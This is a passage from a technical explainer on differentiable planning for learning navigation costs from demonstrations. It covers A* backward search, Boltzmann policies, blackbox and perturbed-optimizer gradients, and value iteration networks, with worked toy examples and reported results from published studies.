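A convolutional neural network then computes the costs from the occupancy probabilities. Wang and colleagues also tried a much simpler rule, in which a move costs a small amount $s$ if the cells at both ends are free and a large amount $l$ if either is occupied. The robot doesn't know which is the case, so it uses the expected cost. With $s = 1$, $l = 100$ and a 10% chance that each cell is occupied, both cells are free with probability 0.81, and the move costs $0.81 \times 1 + 0.19 \times 100 = 19.8$. (The printed formula multiplies the small cost by the probability that both cells are occupied, which looks like a slip.)

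### Searching backwards from the goal

The Boltzmann policy needs a cost-to-go for every available action, of which there are eight if the robot can move to any neighbouring cell. A\* normally starts at the robot and returns one route, which gives the cost-to-go of only one action. Starting at the goal gives all eight in a single search.

The search stores a number $g(x)$ for each cell it reaches, the lowest cost found so far for getting from that cell to the goal. Cells whose $g$ may still fall are in a list called OPEN, and cells whose $g$ is final are in a list called CLOSED. In each round, the search moves the cell with the lowest sum of $g$ and a heuristic from OPEN to CLOSED. The heuristic is a quick estimate of the cost of getting from the robot to that cell. The search then checks every cell from which one move leads to the newly closed cell. If that move gives a lower-cost path to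 the goal than the best one known so far, the search lowers the cell's $g$ and stores a pointer to the next cell on the path.

In the later version by Wang and colleagues, the search stops once all of the robot's neighbours are in CLOSED. Then, for each action $u$,

$$Q(x,u) = c(x,u) + g(f(x,u))$$

which is the cost of the move plus the cost of the best path from wherever the move leads. For a neighbour that is not yet in CLOSED, the same sum only gives an upper bound on $Q$. The first version tolerated such bounds, and assigned equal probabilities to the actions in states that the search had not reached.

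The heuristic must never exceed the true cost, which takes some care to ensure when training keeps changing the costs. If every move costs at least 1, the number of moves needed on an empty map is a safe estimate. A heuristic of zero is safe for any non-negative costs, but it turns A\* into Dijkstra's algorithm, which isn't guided towards the robot and so usually closes many more cells.

Unlike value iteration networks, A\* searches only part of the map, so it skips many cells that the robot has never seen and whose costs are guesses.

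This model of the expert is slightly inconsistent. A Boltzmann expert can choose a suboptimal action at any step, but $Q$ is computed as if every action after the current one were optimal. Maximum-entropy methods include the later randomness in the cost-to-go, which takes more computation. Leaving it out keeps each $Q$ an ordinary shortest-path cost, which makes the derivative simple.

### Reading the derivative off the best path

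Let $\mathcal{T}(x,u)$ be the set of routes that start in state $x$ with action $u$ and end at the goal. In terms of visitation counts, the cost-to-go is

$$Q(x,u) = \min_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}(x,u)} c^\top \mu_\tau$$

The rule from maximum margin planning applies again: find the best route, hold it fixed and differentiate. If $\tau^*$ is the best route, then

$$\frac{\partial Q(x,u)}{\partial c(x',u')} = \mu_{\tau^*}(x',u')$$

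The derivative of the cost-to-go with respect to the cost of a move is the number of times the best path uses that move. On the textbook map from the first section, the detour from point e costs 7 in total, starting with a move to f that costs 2. If that move cost 2.1, the detour would cost 7.1, and the direct route to h would still cost 8.

The system gets the counts by following the stored pointers from each of the robot's neighbouring cells to the goal. It doesn't need a record of A\*'s additions and comparisons, or of the order in which cells entered and left the lists. A map of 100 by 100 cells has about 80,000 state-action pairs, but a path of 100 moves has only 100 non-zero counts. Wang and colleagues store the counts as a sparse matrix and add the planner to their neural-network software as a custom operation. Its forward pass runs A\*, and its backward pass multiplies the incoming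 error by that matrix.

Wang and colleagues justify this formula with a lemma that is false in general. It states that if $f(x,y)$ is convex in $x$, then the minimum of $f$ over $y$ is also convex in $x$, and differentiating at the minimising $y$ gives a subgradient. This holds for a maximum, but not always for a minimum. For example, $x$ and $-x$ are both convex, but the smaller of the two is $-|x|$, which has a peak at zero and so isn't convex.

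$Q$ is a minimum of linear functions of the costs, so it is concave. On the toy map, with a road weight of 1, the minimum route cost is 2 at a grass weight of 0, 5 at a weight of 2, and 6 at a weight of 4. The middle cost of 5 is above the average of the other two, 4, which would be impossible if the function were convex.

The path counts are therefore a supergradient, a slope whose flat surface lies on or above the function. For any other costs $c'$,

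$$Q(c') \;\le\; c'^\top\mu_{\tau^*} \;=\; Q(c) + \mu_{\tau^*}^\top (c' - c)$$

The inequality holds because $\tau^*$ is still one of the available routes under the new costs, though there may now be a cheaper one.

The correction leaves the formula as it is. Where one route is strictly the cheapest, $Q$ has an ordinary gradient, and the gradient equals the path counts whichever name one gives them. At a tie, any of the tied routes will still do. The correction does change what one can prove about training. The loss for a single expert action $u^*$ is

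$$L = -\log \pi(u^* \mid x) = \frac{Q(x,u^*)}{\alpha} + \log \sum_u \exp\!\left(-\frac{Q(x,u)}{\alpha}\right)$$

The first term is concave in the costs and the second is convex, so their sum may be neither. In maximum margin planning, the demonstration fixes the expert's entire route, and the cost of a fixed route is linear in the costs. Here the demonstration fixes only the first move, and the planner picks the lowest-cost continuation. The convergence guarantees for maximum margin planning therefore don't apply, even if the cost is a weighted sum of features.

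### Assembling the chain rule

Differentiating the loss with respect to the cost-to-go of each action gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial Q(x,u)} = \frac{\mathbb{1}[u = u^*] - \pi(u \mid x)}{\alpha}$$

where $\mathbb{1}[u = u^*]$ is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for the others. The derivative is positive for the expert's action, so gradient descent makes that action cheaper. It is negative for every other action, and largest in size for the ones that the policy wrongly favours. The full gradient for one recorded step is

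$$\frac{dL}{d\theta} = \sum_u \frac{\mathbb{1}[u = u^*] - \pi(u \mid x)}{\alpha} \sum_{x',u'} \mu_{\tau^*_u}(x',u')\, \frac{\partial c(x',u')}{\partial \theta}$$

where $\tau^*_u$ is the best route that starts with action $u$. The total gradient adds this up over all steps of all demonstrations. Ordinary backpropagation supplies the last factor, including the part that runs through the costs into the map parameters $\psi_k$.

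The gradient with respect to the costs is $1/\alpha$ times the difference between two sets of counts of how many times each cost appears in a route. The first set comes from the best route after the expert's action, and the second is the average over the best routes after each action, weighted by the policy's probabilities. This closely resembles the "demonstrated minus planned" update of maximum margin planning. If all the routes end with the same stretch of road, its counts cancel, and this step gives the learner no information about that stretch.

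The published equations have the opposite sign. All three papers by Wang, Dhiman and Atanasov give $\mathbb{1}[u = u^*] - \pi(u \mid x)$, up to the temperature, as the derivative of $\log \pi(u^* \mid x)$, but it is the derivative of $-\log \pi(u^* \mid x)$. They then add the minus sign from the loss, so the printed gradient has the wrong sign, and the journal version of the last paper still has the error. A programmer who copied the equation would train the learner to assign higher costs to the expert's actions. The error probably didn't affect the experiments. In the implementation that Wang and colleagues describe, the custom operation only needs the derivative of $Q$, and the software computes the derivative of the loss automatically. The trained networks also match more than 90% of the expert's actions, which would be hard to explain if they had been trained with the wrong sign.

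We can check this on the toy map by treating the three routes as three first actions, each with a single continuation, and setting the temperature to 1. At the learner's first guess, $w = (1, 2)$, the values are as follows.

| First action | Cost-to-go | Policy | Derivative of loss | Road and grass cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (expert) | 6 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 6, 0 |
| B | 6 | 0.21 | −0.21 | 2, 2 |
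| C | 5 | 0.58 | −0.58 | 3, 1 |

Multiplying each derivative by the cell counts in its row and summing gives a gradient of about 2.58 for the road weight and −1.00 for the grass weight. A step of 0.1 moves the weights to about $(0.74, 2.10)$. The probability of the expert's action rises from 21% to 41%, and the loss falls from about 1.55 to 0.89. Route C still has a slightly lower cost than A (4.33 versus 4.45), but one more step of the same size makes A's cost lower. With the sign as printed, the first step would raise the loss to 2.39.

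At the same starting weights, the loss that counted off-route cells had a derivative of exactly zero. The Boltzmann loss has a nonzero derivative because it also depends on how close the expert's action is to having the lowest cost. It keeps falling after the planner has switched to route A, because a wider cost gap between A and the alternatives makes the expert's choice even more probable.

Multiplying every cost by 10 has the same effect on the policy as dividing the temperature by 10. The first paper leaves the temperature at 1, so the scale of the learned costs has to reflect how consistently the expert picks the lowest-cost action.

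If a task has steps that must happen in a certain order, the state can record the robot's progress through them as well as its position on a map. A learner can infer the order from demonstrations as a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a limited number of stages, and plan over combinations of stage and position. The planner still searches a graph for the lowest-cost path, so it can still pass the error back to the costs.

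### Tests on random grids

Wang and colleagues tested the method on random obstacle maps of 16 by 16 and 100 by 100 cells. The robot could move to any of eight neighbouring cells, and its noisy lidar had a range of 2.5 cells on the small maps and 10 on the large ones. The training sets contained 7,638 small maps and 970 large ones, with ten demonstrations on each.

An A\* planner with access to the complete map produced the demonstrations, so the expert could turn early to avoid a dead end that the learner's lidar had not yet reached. A cost function computed from the partial map can account for such a turn only by learning what unexplored terrain tends to look like. The tests therefore don't represent demonstrations by a human driver who sees roughly what the robot sees.

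The researchers compared three versions of their system with a baseline, DeepMaxEnt, a maximum-entropy method from 2016. The three versions differed only in how they computed costs from the map. DeepMaxEnt uses a neural network to turn lidar readings directly into costs, without building up a map over time, and plans by value iteration. The researchers measured the share of expert actions that each method predicted correctly on validation maps. They also ran each method from start to goal on 952 small and 122 large test maps, and counted a run as a success if the robot arrived without a collision in at most twice as many steps as the shortest path.

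| Method | Actions matched, small maps | Success, small maps | Actions matched, large maps | Success, large maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMaxEnt | 93.6% | 90.9% | 93.7% | 31.1% |
| Map with neural-network cost | 90.5% | 96.7% | 95.1% | 90.1% |
| Map with two learned costs | 62.1% | 97.2% | 62.1% | 84.4% |
| Map with hand-set costs (1 and 100) | 59.5% | 99.7% | 42.2% | 100.0% |

On large maps, the neural-network version reached the goal in 110 of 122 tests and DeepMaxEnt in only 38, though the two matched nearly the same share of the expert's actions. On small maps, DeepMaxEnt matched more actions but still reached the goal less often. The validation score and the action loss cover only states the expert visited, whereas a mistake in a test run affects every later step.

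The two scores differ even more with the hand-set costs. The robot reached its goal on every large map but matched only 42.2% of the expert's actions. Wang and colleagues attribute the low match to a cost rule that concentrates on avoiding obstacles and has little capacity left for imitation. Ties may also lower the match, because an open grid usually has many equally short routes, and a robot that takes a different one from the expert gets a lower imitation score without driving any worse.

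The version with two learned costs includes the hand-set version as a special case, since training could have left $s$ at 1 and $l$ at 100. Training instead found values that halved the validation loss on large maps, from 1.32 to 0.66, and brought the robot's paths closer to the expert's. But success fell from 100% to 84.4%, so the hand-set costs were better for getting the robot to arrive safely. The lower imitation loss came with more failures even though the model had only two cost parameters and a great deal of data.

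It is unclear how much of the advantage over DeepMaxEnt comes from the new gradient, because the researchers' system also had a map that accumulated readings, a different model of the expert and a different planner. They attribute DeepMaxEnt's poor performance on large maps to its inability to accumulate readings in a map. A cleaner test would have given both methods the same map and changed only the planner and its derivative.

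The hand-set version gives some direct evidence that the gradient works, because the sensor model was the only part that training could change. The error had to pass back through the search and the fixed cost rule to reach the sensor parameters, and the resulting maps were good enough for the robot to avoid every obstacle on the large grids. However, the researchers didn't report how an untrained sensor model would have done.

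A\* planned faster than value iteration, taking 0.02 ms rather than 0.2 ms per plan on a small map and 0.6 ms rather than 14 ms on a large one. Planning once for each of the 460,000 training samples from the large maps, one at a time, would take under five minutes with A\* and nearly two hours with value iteration. But A\* ran as C++ code on an ordinary processor and value iteration ran in PyTorch on a graphics processor, so the difference may partly reflect the implementations and hardware rather than the algorithms. The timings also cover only the forward pass. Wang and colleagues claim a large gain in training efficiency but report no training times.

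### Maps with terrain types and simulated driving

The map of terrain types described in the first section stores a separate log-odds value for every class in each cell, so it can distinguish a pavement from a road, which an occupancy map can't. With this map, each sensor reading comes with a class label, but the search and its derivative stay the same.

Wang and colleagues first tried this on grids where they knew the expert's true costs: 1 for entering an empty cell, 0.5 for lawn, 10 for lava and 100 for a wall. The robot could move in four directions and see three cells ahead. It reached the goal on 93.0% of the small test maps, against 85.5% for DeepMaxEnt, and on 95.6% of the larger maps of 64 by 64 cells, against 86.3%. The learned costs, like the true ones, were higher for walls and lava than for empty cells, and lower for lawn. The researchers show this in pictures of a few maps and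 don't compare the learned numbers with the true ones, so it is hard to say how well the method recovered the ratios between costs.

These tests also measured the total time needed to choose one action. Their system took 2.7 ms on the small maps and 3.1 ms on the larger ones, while DeepMaxEnt took 5.8 ms and 19.7 ms. The advantage on small maps is much smaller than the tenfold gap in planning time alone, but it grows with map size.

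The driving tests used CARLA, an urban driving simulator. Wang, Dhiman and Atanasov (2020), in *Learning Navigation Costs from Demonstration with Semantic Observations*, collected up to 100 routes in each of five towns from CARLA's built-in navigation agent, which keeps to its lane and stays off the pavement. They trained on four towns and tested on the fifth, which was the largest. The car had a lidar with a range of 20 metres and four cameras that supplied a class label for each lidar point. There was no other traffic. Wang and colleagues later repeated the test with smaller map cells and held back one of the four training towns for validation.

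| Test | Method | Actions matched | Success | Distance from expert's path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | DeepMaxEnt | 86.1% | 92% | 4.52 |
| First | DeepMaxEnt with labels | 82.7% | 88% | 4.48 |
| First | Map with labels | 90.5% | 91% | 3.04 |
| Later | DeepMaxEnt | 85.3% | 89% | 4.33 |
| Later | DeepMaxEnt with labels | 82.6% | 87% | 4.75 |
| Later | Map with labels | 94.2% | 93% | 2.54 |

The map-based system predicted more of the expert's actions in both tests, and its paths were closer to the expert's by about a third in the first test and two fifths in the later one. Its success rate was one percentage point lower than plain DeepMaxEnt's in the first test and four points higher in the later one, but with roughly 100 test routes, chance could easily produce either difference.

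DeepMaxEnt matched fewer actions in both tests when it was given the class labels. In the first paper, Wang and colleagues suspected that reducing each cell to its most common label had discarded information. In the later test, they gave DeepMaxEnt the number of points of each class instead, and it still got worse, so they suspected overfitting. The labels alone apparently don't explain why the map-based system imitates better. Accumulating the evidence over time seems to matter more, though the planner and the expert model also differed between the two systems.

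In one picture from the first driving test, the network gave a low cost to the road ahead of the car at a junction, a medium cost to the pavement, and a high cost to the road behind. Wang and colleagues point out that these costs steer the car effectively towards its goal. But the road behind is still road, and an expert who wanted to turn round would presumably rather drive on it than on the pavement. In this case, the network had learned something closer to a direction of travel than a preference among surfaces, and the imitation loss did not penalise this.

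The labels in these tests came from the simulator, so they were far cleaner than those of a real camera system. The researchers later randomly assigned wrong labels to 20% of the image pixels and found very little effect on the car's choices, since each map cell combines many readings. Real labelling errors tend to do more harm, because a camera system that mistakes wet pavement for road will often make the same mistake in the next frame.

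Moving traffic caused more trouble in a further set of simulations, where the car had to overtake a slower vehicle. The car completed 92% of the test routes and collided in 2% when it could stay in its lane, but completed 84% and collided in 12% when it had to change lanes. The map records the other vehicle only as a group of occupied cells, with no estimate of its speed. The researchers also tried letting old observations fade so that the vehicle would leave less of a trail on the map. With the strongest fading, the collision rate in the lane-changing test doubled to 24%, apparently because the map then held weaker evidence that a vehicle was there.

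## Gradients for errors in whole discrete routes

The action loss scores each decision separately. A loss that penalises a bad route as a whole depends on the route itself, so it has the zero derivative described in the first section. On the toy map at $(1, 2)$, small changes to the weights leave the planner on route C, and only larger changes switch it to another route.

Vlastelica, Paulus and colleagues (2019) stress in *Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers* that the derivative exists for almost all costs but is zero, so computing it exactly doesn't help. The learner could look for the jumps by changing one cost at a time by a larger amount and replanning, but a map with 80,000 state-action pairs would require 80,000 planning runs per update.

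### Planning again with the loss added

Their alternative, blackbox differentiation, takes one extra planning run and works with any planner that minimises a total of the form $c^\top\mu$. The learner does the following:

1. It plans with the current costs $c$ and gets a route with counts $\hat\mu$.
2. It computes the slope of the loss with respect to those counts, $\partial L/\partial\mu$.
3. It adds $\lambda$ times this slope to the costs, where $\lambda$ is a positive number chosen in advance, and plans again to get $\mu_\lambda$.
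4. It uses $(\mu_\lambda - \hat\mu)/\lambda$ as the gradient with respect to the costs.

On the toy map, the loss counts off-route cells, so its slope is 1 for every cell off route A and 0 for those on it. Step 3 therefore adds $4\lambda$ to the cost of B and $2\lambda$ to the cost of C. With $\lambda = 0.4$, routes A, B and C cost 6, 7.6 and 5.8, so the planner returns C again and the gradient is zero. With $\lambda = 2$, they cost 6, 14 and 9, so the planner switches to A. The feature counts of A minus those of C are $(3, -1)$, and dividing by 2 gives a gradient of $(1.5, -0.5)$. Gradient descent then correctly lowers the road weight and raises the grass weight.

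Vlastelica and colleagues prove that this is the exact gradient of a substitute loss:

$$L_\lambda(c) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big[\min_\mu\{c^\top\mu + \lambda L(\mu)\} - \min_\mu c^\top\mu\Big]$$

If $L$ isn't linear in the counts, the method first replaces it with its linear approximation at the current plan. Both minima change continuously with the costs, so their difference does too. With the road weight fixed at 1, the substitute compares with the real loss as follows.

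| Grass weight | Route returned | Real loss | Substitute, λ = 0.4 | Substitute, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | B | 4 | 3.25 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | C | 2 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 2 | C | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2.6 | C | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 3.5 | A | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With $\lambda = 0.4$, the substitute matches the real loss for grass weights from 1 to 2.2, then slopes down to zero at 3. With $\lambda = 2$, it slopes down everywhere below 3 but understates the loss. A larger $\lambda$ gives a useful slope over a wider range of costs but makes the substitute less accurate. Vlastelica and colleagues recommend making the added term about as large as the costs, and found the exact value mattered little. Earlier researchers had used the same update but recommended a $\lambda$ close to zero, which in this example makes the gradient zero again.

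Maximum margin planning also plans with altered costs, but it subtracts the loss. At $(1, 2)$ that returns B, the route that most badly violates the margin, and the update lowers the cost of the expert's route relative to B's. Adding the loss instead returns A, a better route than the current plan, and the update lowers A's cost relative to the current plan's. Blackbox differentiation doesn't require the expert's route, only the gradient of a loss with respect to the plan, so the planner can be placed in the middle of a network, with more layers between the plan and the final error.

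The method does not itself enforce a margin between the expert's route and the alternatives. With $\lambda = 2$ and a step size of 0.1, two steps take the weights to $(0.7, 2.1)$, where A and C both cost 4.2. Once the planner returns A, the second plan is also A, so the gradient is zero and training stops, even if the expert's route is only barely the cheapest.

### Averaging plans over random costs

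Instead of changing the costs in one chosen direction, Berthet, Blondel and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Differentiable Perturbed Optimizers*, change them at random. They add noise $\varepsilon Z$ to the costs, plan, and average the visitation counts over many draws:

$$\bar\mu(c) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mu^*(c + \varepsilon Z)\big]$$

The planner still switches abruptly between plans, but the probability of each plan changes smoothly with the costs. Suppose we add normal noise with standard deviation 1 to only the grass weight on the toy map. At $(1, 2)$ the planner returns B in 16% of draws, C in 68% and A in 16%, and the average loss is 2. Raising the grass weight slightly makes A more likely and B less likely, and the derivative of the average loss with respect to that weight is about −0.97.

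The learner can estimate this derivative without knowing how the planner works. For noise from a standard normal distribution,

$$\frac{\partial\bar\mu}{\partial c} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mu^*(c+\varepsilon Z)\,Z^\top\big]$$

so it multiplies each plan by the noise that produced it, averages the results and divides by $\varepsilon$. On the toy map, draws that make grass more expensive tend to produce route A, and draws that make it cheaper tend to produce B. The average picks up that association. The runs don't depend on each other, so a computer can do them in parallel.

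Choosing the noise scale, $\varepsilon$, involves the same kind of compromise as choosing $\lambda$. In theory the derivative of the average plan never vanishes, but with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ on the toy map the derivative of the loss is only about −0.00003. With $\varepsilon = 10$ it is −0.16, but the planner is mostly responding to noise. Berthet and colleagues prove that the average plan costs more than the best plan by at most a constant times $\varepsilon$. Normally distributed noise will sometimes make a cell's cost negative, which Dijkstra's algorithm can't handle, so an implementation needs some way to keep the costs positive.

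The Boltzmann policy is the special case in which the planner makes a single choice from a list and the noise on each option follows a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve used in the statistics of extremes). If the noise is added to map cells instead, the costs of routes that share cells rise or fall together. The route probabilities then have no simple formula, but sampling a route takes only one planning run.

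### Losses that avoid differentiating the route

A learner that has the expert's whole route can use a surrogate loss whose slope needs only the plans themselves. The simplest is the suboptimality loss, the cost of the expert's route minus that of the cheapest route, both computed with the guessed costs:

$$c^\top\mu_E - \min_\mu c^\top\mu$$

At $(1, 2)$ the suboptimality loss is $6 - 5 = 1$. Its gradient is the expert's feature counts minus the plan's, $(3, -1)$, which is twice the blackbox gradient for $\lambda = 2$. Whenever the second plan in blackbox differentiation is the expert's route, the substitute loss is the suboptimality loss divided by $\lambda$.

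Sun, Liu and Li (2023) point out in *Maximum Optimality Margin* that setting all costs to zero brings this loss to zero, the same trivial solution that the margin rules out in maximum margin planning. Two methods can rule it out here, and both keep the loss convex in the costs.

One is to require a margin. Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani (2023), in *Learning in Inverse Optimization*, define the augmented suboptimality loss as

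$$\max_\mu\{c^\top\mu_E - c^\top\mu + d(\mu_E, \mu)\}$$

where $d$ measures how far a route is from the expert's. Inverse optimisation is the operations-research name for inferring an objective from optimal decisions. If $d$ counts differing cells, the cost is a weighted sum of features and the learner prefers small weights, the resulting problem is the same as maximum margin planning, which a different field had reached 17 years earlier. With the off-route count as $d$, all-zero costs give a loss of 4 on the toy map instead of zero.

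The margin also affects which costs the learner picks when many fit. If weights can't be negative, every pair whose grass weight is at least three times its road weight explains route A. These pairs form a wedge about 18 degrees wide. Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel (2021), in *Contextual Inverse Optimization*, prove that the choice with the smallest worst-case error on new problems is the axis of the narrowest cone containing all the costs that fit. On the toy map, the grass weight on this axis is about 6.2 times the road weight. With many features, finding the axis is computationally intractable in general. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues instead look for the cost vector furthest in angle from the edges of the set of costs that fit, which is the most robust to changes in the demonstrations. Finding this vector is a convex problem, and the augmented suboptimality loss extends it to demonstrations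 that contradict each other.

The other way to close the loophole is to add noise. Berthet and colleagues use a Fenchel-Young loss, which up to a constant is

$$c^\top\mu_E - \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_\mu\,(c+\varepsilon Z)^\top\mu\Big], \qquad\text{with gradient}\qquad \mu_E - \bar\mu(c)$$

The gradient is the expert's counts minus the average plan's, so the learner needs only the average plan, not its derivative. If all costs are zero, the noise alone determines the route, the average plan differs from the expert's, and the loss is positive. With the same noise on the grass weight as before, the gradient at $(1, 2)$ is about $(2.68, -1.00)$, close to the $(2.58, -1.00)$ that the Boltzmann loss gave. The gradient doesn't drop to zero when the planner first returns A, because some noisy draws still produce other routes. One noisy plan per update can be enough, since its errors average out over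 training.

A planner's user may care less about matching the expert's cells than about how much more the planned route costs than the best one. The "smart predict, then optimise" (SPO) loss measures this difference, called the regret, using the true costs. If the true weights are $(1, 4)$, planning C instead of A has a regret of 1. If they are $(1, 10)$, the regret is 7. The demonstration of route A is consistent with both pairs of weights, so the learner can't compute the regret from it. A delivery firm that predicts tomorrow's travel times and measures them afterwards does have the true costs, so it could use this loss.

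The regret is a step function of the predicted costs, so Elmachtoub and Grigas replaced it with a convex surrogate called SPO+. According to Sun and colleagues, the known guarantee is weak because when the error in SPO+ shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, the bound on the regret shrinks only with the fourth root. Halving that bound therefore takes 16 times as many examples, instead of four. They add that Fenchel-Young training had no comparable finite-sample bound, and that drawing many noise samples per gradient multiplies the planning runs.

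### Learning terrain costs from images

Vlastelica and colleagues tested blackbox differentiation on maps drawn with terrain tiles from the video game Warcraft II. Each terrain type had a fixed cost between 0.8 and 9.2, which was not given to the learner. The training set for each map size had 10,000 images, each labelled with the lowest-cost path from the top-left corner to the bottom-right. The first layers of ResNet18, a standard image network, turned the image into a grid of costs, and Dijkstra's algorithm planned a path through it. The loss was the Hamming distance, the number of cells on either the predicted or the labelled path but not both, and $\lambda$ was 20. Because many maps had several lowest-cost paths, a predicted path counted as correct if its total cost under the true terrain costs was the lowest possible.

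| Map size | Network with planner, new maps | ResNet18 alone, new maps | ResNet18 alone, training maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 12 | 96.0% | 23.0% | 100.0% |
| 18 × 18 | 94.4% | 0.7% | 99.9% |
| 24 × 24 | 94.4% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| 30 × 30 | 94.0% | 0.0% | 95.6% |

The network without a planner memorised the training paths but could hardly find a path on a new map. With the planner, it only had to learn what each kind of terrain costs, and accuracy barely fell as the maps grew. This is good evidence that the gradient can train a cost network from whole routes. However, human demonstrations on real terrain are much less tidy than this data, in which the labels were optimal paths, the costs depended only on terrain visible in the image, and the start and goal never moved.

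The same researchers also tested the method with an approximate solver, using tours of world capitals instead of paths. The network saw only the countries' flags and had to learn where each capital was. With 20 cities, the solver found the best tour in 48.6% of tests using the learned locations and in 54.4% using the true ones. Most of the failures therefore came from the solver, and training had still found useful locations.

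### Which gradient works better

Berthet and colleagues repeated the 12 × 12 terrain test with the same network and the Fenchel-Young loss, using one noisy plan per example. Their network also accurately predicted paths on new maps after a few passes through the data. They published the comparison with blackbox differentiation only as training curves for this map size, so it gives little evidence about larger maps or imperfect demonstrations.

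Their more detailed comparison was on ranking, where a linear model predicts the order of a set of labels and a sorting algorithm takes the place of the planner. They measured rank correlation on 21 datasets. With tuned noise, the Fenchel-Young loss scored higher than blackbox differentiation on 17 datasets and tied to two decimal places on the other four. It scored higher than a plain regression that ignored the sorting step on 11 datasets, tied on four and scored lower on six. Many of the gaps were small. They wrote their own version of the blackbox method for this test, and they describe a search over noise levels but none over $\lambda$.

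The ranking tests also included a squared loss whose error was passed back through the average plan using the derivative formula above. On a dataset for identifying authors, this loss scored 0.28 before the researchers tuned the noise level and 0.93 afterwards, while the Fenchel-Young loss scored 0.95 both times. A loss that avoids the planner's derivative seems the safer choice when the learner has complete demonstrations, but that option isn't available when the error comes from further down a network.

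*Backpropagation through Combinatorial Algorithms* (2022) proposes another alternative, an identity map with a projection. The identity map passes the loss gradient straight back to the costs without running the planner again. *Managing Solution Stability in Decision-Focused Learning with Cost Regularization* (2026) still presents perturbed optimisers in essentially their 2020 form, though it omits the division by $\varepsilon$, which only rescales the gradient while $\varepsilon$ is fixed. Perturbed optimisers have lasted, but that doesn't show they find better routes than the blackbox method.

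### Planning around moving obstacles

*Neuro-algorithmic Policies enable Fast Combinatorial Generalization* (Vlastelica, Rolínek and Martius, 2021) applied the blackbox gradient to games with moving obstacles. One network takes two successive frames and predicts a cost for every cell at every future time step, so a cell's cost can be high just for the time steps when an obstacle will cross it. A second network predicts the start and the goal. Dijkstra's algorithm then searches a graph that has a copy of each cell for each time step and lets the agent move or wait. The agent takes the first action of the plan, then replans from the new frames.

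Neural A\* search, which Yonetani and colleagues introduced in 2020, also puts a shortest-path planner inside a network. Its costs don't change over time, and it doesn't choose intermediate goals or replan as the agent acts.

To deal with the missing margin, Vlastelica and colleagues raise the cost of the expert's cells by a fixed amount during training and lower the cost of all other cells by the same amount. This is loss-augmented planning again, which makes the expert's route harder to choose in the forward run. The backward run then adds the loss to find a better plan.

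In a test game built for the study, a fox has to reach a jewel past moving boxes. After training on 30 demonstrations on a 5 × 5 grid, the method solved about a third of 1,000 new levels, while behavioural cloning with the same demonstrations solved fewer than 50. On a standard set of maze levels, the method solved nearly 80% of new mazes after training on 100. After training on 1,000, it matched PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, trained on 200,000. PPO learns by trial and error without demonstrations, so behavioural cloning is the fairer comparison. The cloning result suggests that much of the gain comes from having a planner in the policy, though the test didn't compare different gradients.

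Planning further ahead helped in the games with moving obstacles but made no difference in the static mazes. In a road-crossing game, a reinforcement-learning method that trains on altered copies of its images succeeded more often than the planner, although the planner's paths were shorter. The planning method also requires the grid and its five actions to be known in advance, and each action has to lead to the same neighbouring cell throughout the game.

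## Backpropagating through the steps of a planning algorithm

Blackbox differentiation runs the planner a second time because it has no access to the planner's internal steps. If each step is a simple operation with a known derivative, the learner can backpropagate through the steps as it would through the layers of a neural network. Researchers call this unrolling. The software keeps the intermediate values from the forward run, then applies the chain rule from the last step back to the first. According to *Learning to Optimize by Differentiable Programming* (Tao, Tong and Tan, 2026), the backward run takes about as much computation as one forward run.

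### Value iteration as a stack of layers

Value iteration finds the cost-to-go of every state on a map by repeating a local update. Let $V_k(x)$ be the estimate, after $k$ rounds, of the lowest cost of getting from $x$ to the goal. It starts at zero for the goal and at a large placeholder value everywhere else. Each round computes

$$Q_{k+1}(x,u) = c(x,u) + V_k(f(x,u)), \qquad V_{k+1}(x) = \min_u Q_{k+1}(x,u)$$

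and leaves the goal at zero. Information about the goal spreads outwards by one move per round.

On a grid, a convolution can look up the neighbours' values. A 3 × 3 filter with a one in the east position and zeros elsewhere copies the value of each cell's eastern neighbour. Eight such filters give eight shifted copies of the value map, one for each move. Adding the costs to these copies gives $Q$, and taking the minimum of $Q$ over the eight moves gives the new $V$. One round is therefore a convolutional layer followed by a minimum, and $K$ rounds are $K$ layers that share the same filters. The version for rewards takes a maximum instead and usually multiplies the next state's value by a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1.

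Suppose that on the toy map at $w = (1, 2)$, the three routes begin with different moves and C joins A for the last two cells. As in the A\* example, the errors entering the planner are 0.79 for route A, −0.21 for B and −0.58 for C. Each addition passes the error on unchanged, both to the cost of the move and to the value of the next cell. Each minimum passes it only to the move that attains the minimum. So 0.79 goes back along route A, one cell per layer, and is added to the derivative for each cell's cost. The other two errors go back along B and C in the same way, so the total is 0.21 on each of the two cells that A and C share. Summed over the cells, these errors give the same gradient for the two weights as A\* did. Unrolling a hard minimum gives the same gradient as A\* as long as there are enough rounds.

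A soft minimum gives a different derivative:

$$V(x) = -\alpha \log \sum_u \exp(-Q(x,u)/\alpha), \qquad \frac{\partial V(x)}{\partial Q(x,u)} = \pi(u \mid x)$$

A soft minimum spreads the error over all the moves in proportion to their Boltzmann probabilities. At point e of the textbook map, the detour costs 7 and the direct move costs 8. A hard minimum sends all the error along the detour, while a soft minimum with a temperature of 1 sends 73% there and 27% along the direct move. The learner therefore gets information about routes that cost slightly more than the best one, and the derivative changes smoothly when two routes change order by cost.

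The soft value is lower than the true minimum, 6.69 instead of 7 here, and the gap can grow from round to round. On a large open grid with eight moves per cell, a cost of 1 per move and a temperature of 1, each extra round lowers the values by about $\log 8 - 1 = 1.08$, so they never converge. The temperature has to be low enough relative to the costs to prevent this.

### Value iteration networks

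This approach began with *Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar, Wu and colleagues, 2016), which built the value iteration network (VIN) from these layers. A convolutional network turns an image of the map into a reward for each cell. The planning layers then run $K$ rounds of value iteration with a hard maximum. A final layer turns the $Q$ values at the robot's current cell into probabilities for the next move. The whole network is trained together with an ordinary classification loss on the expert's moves.

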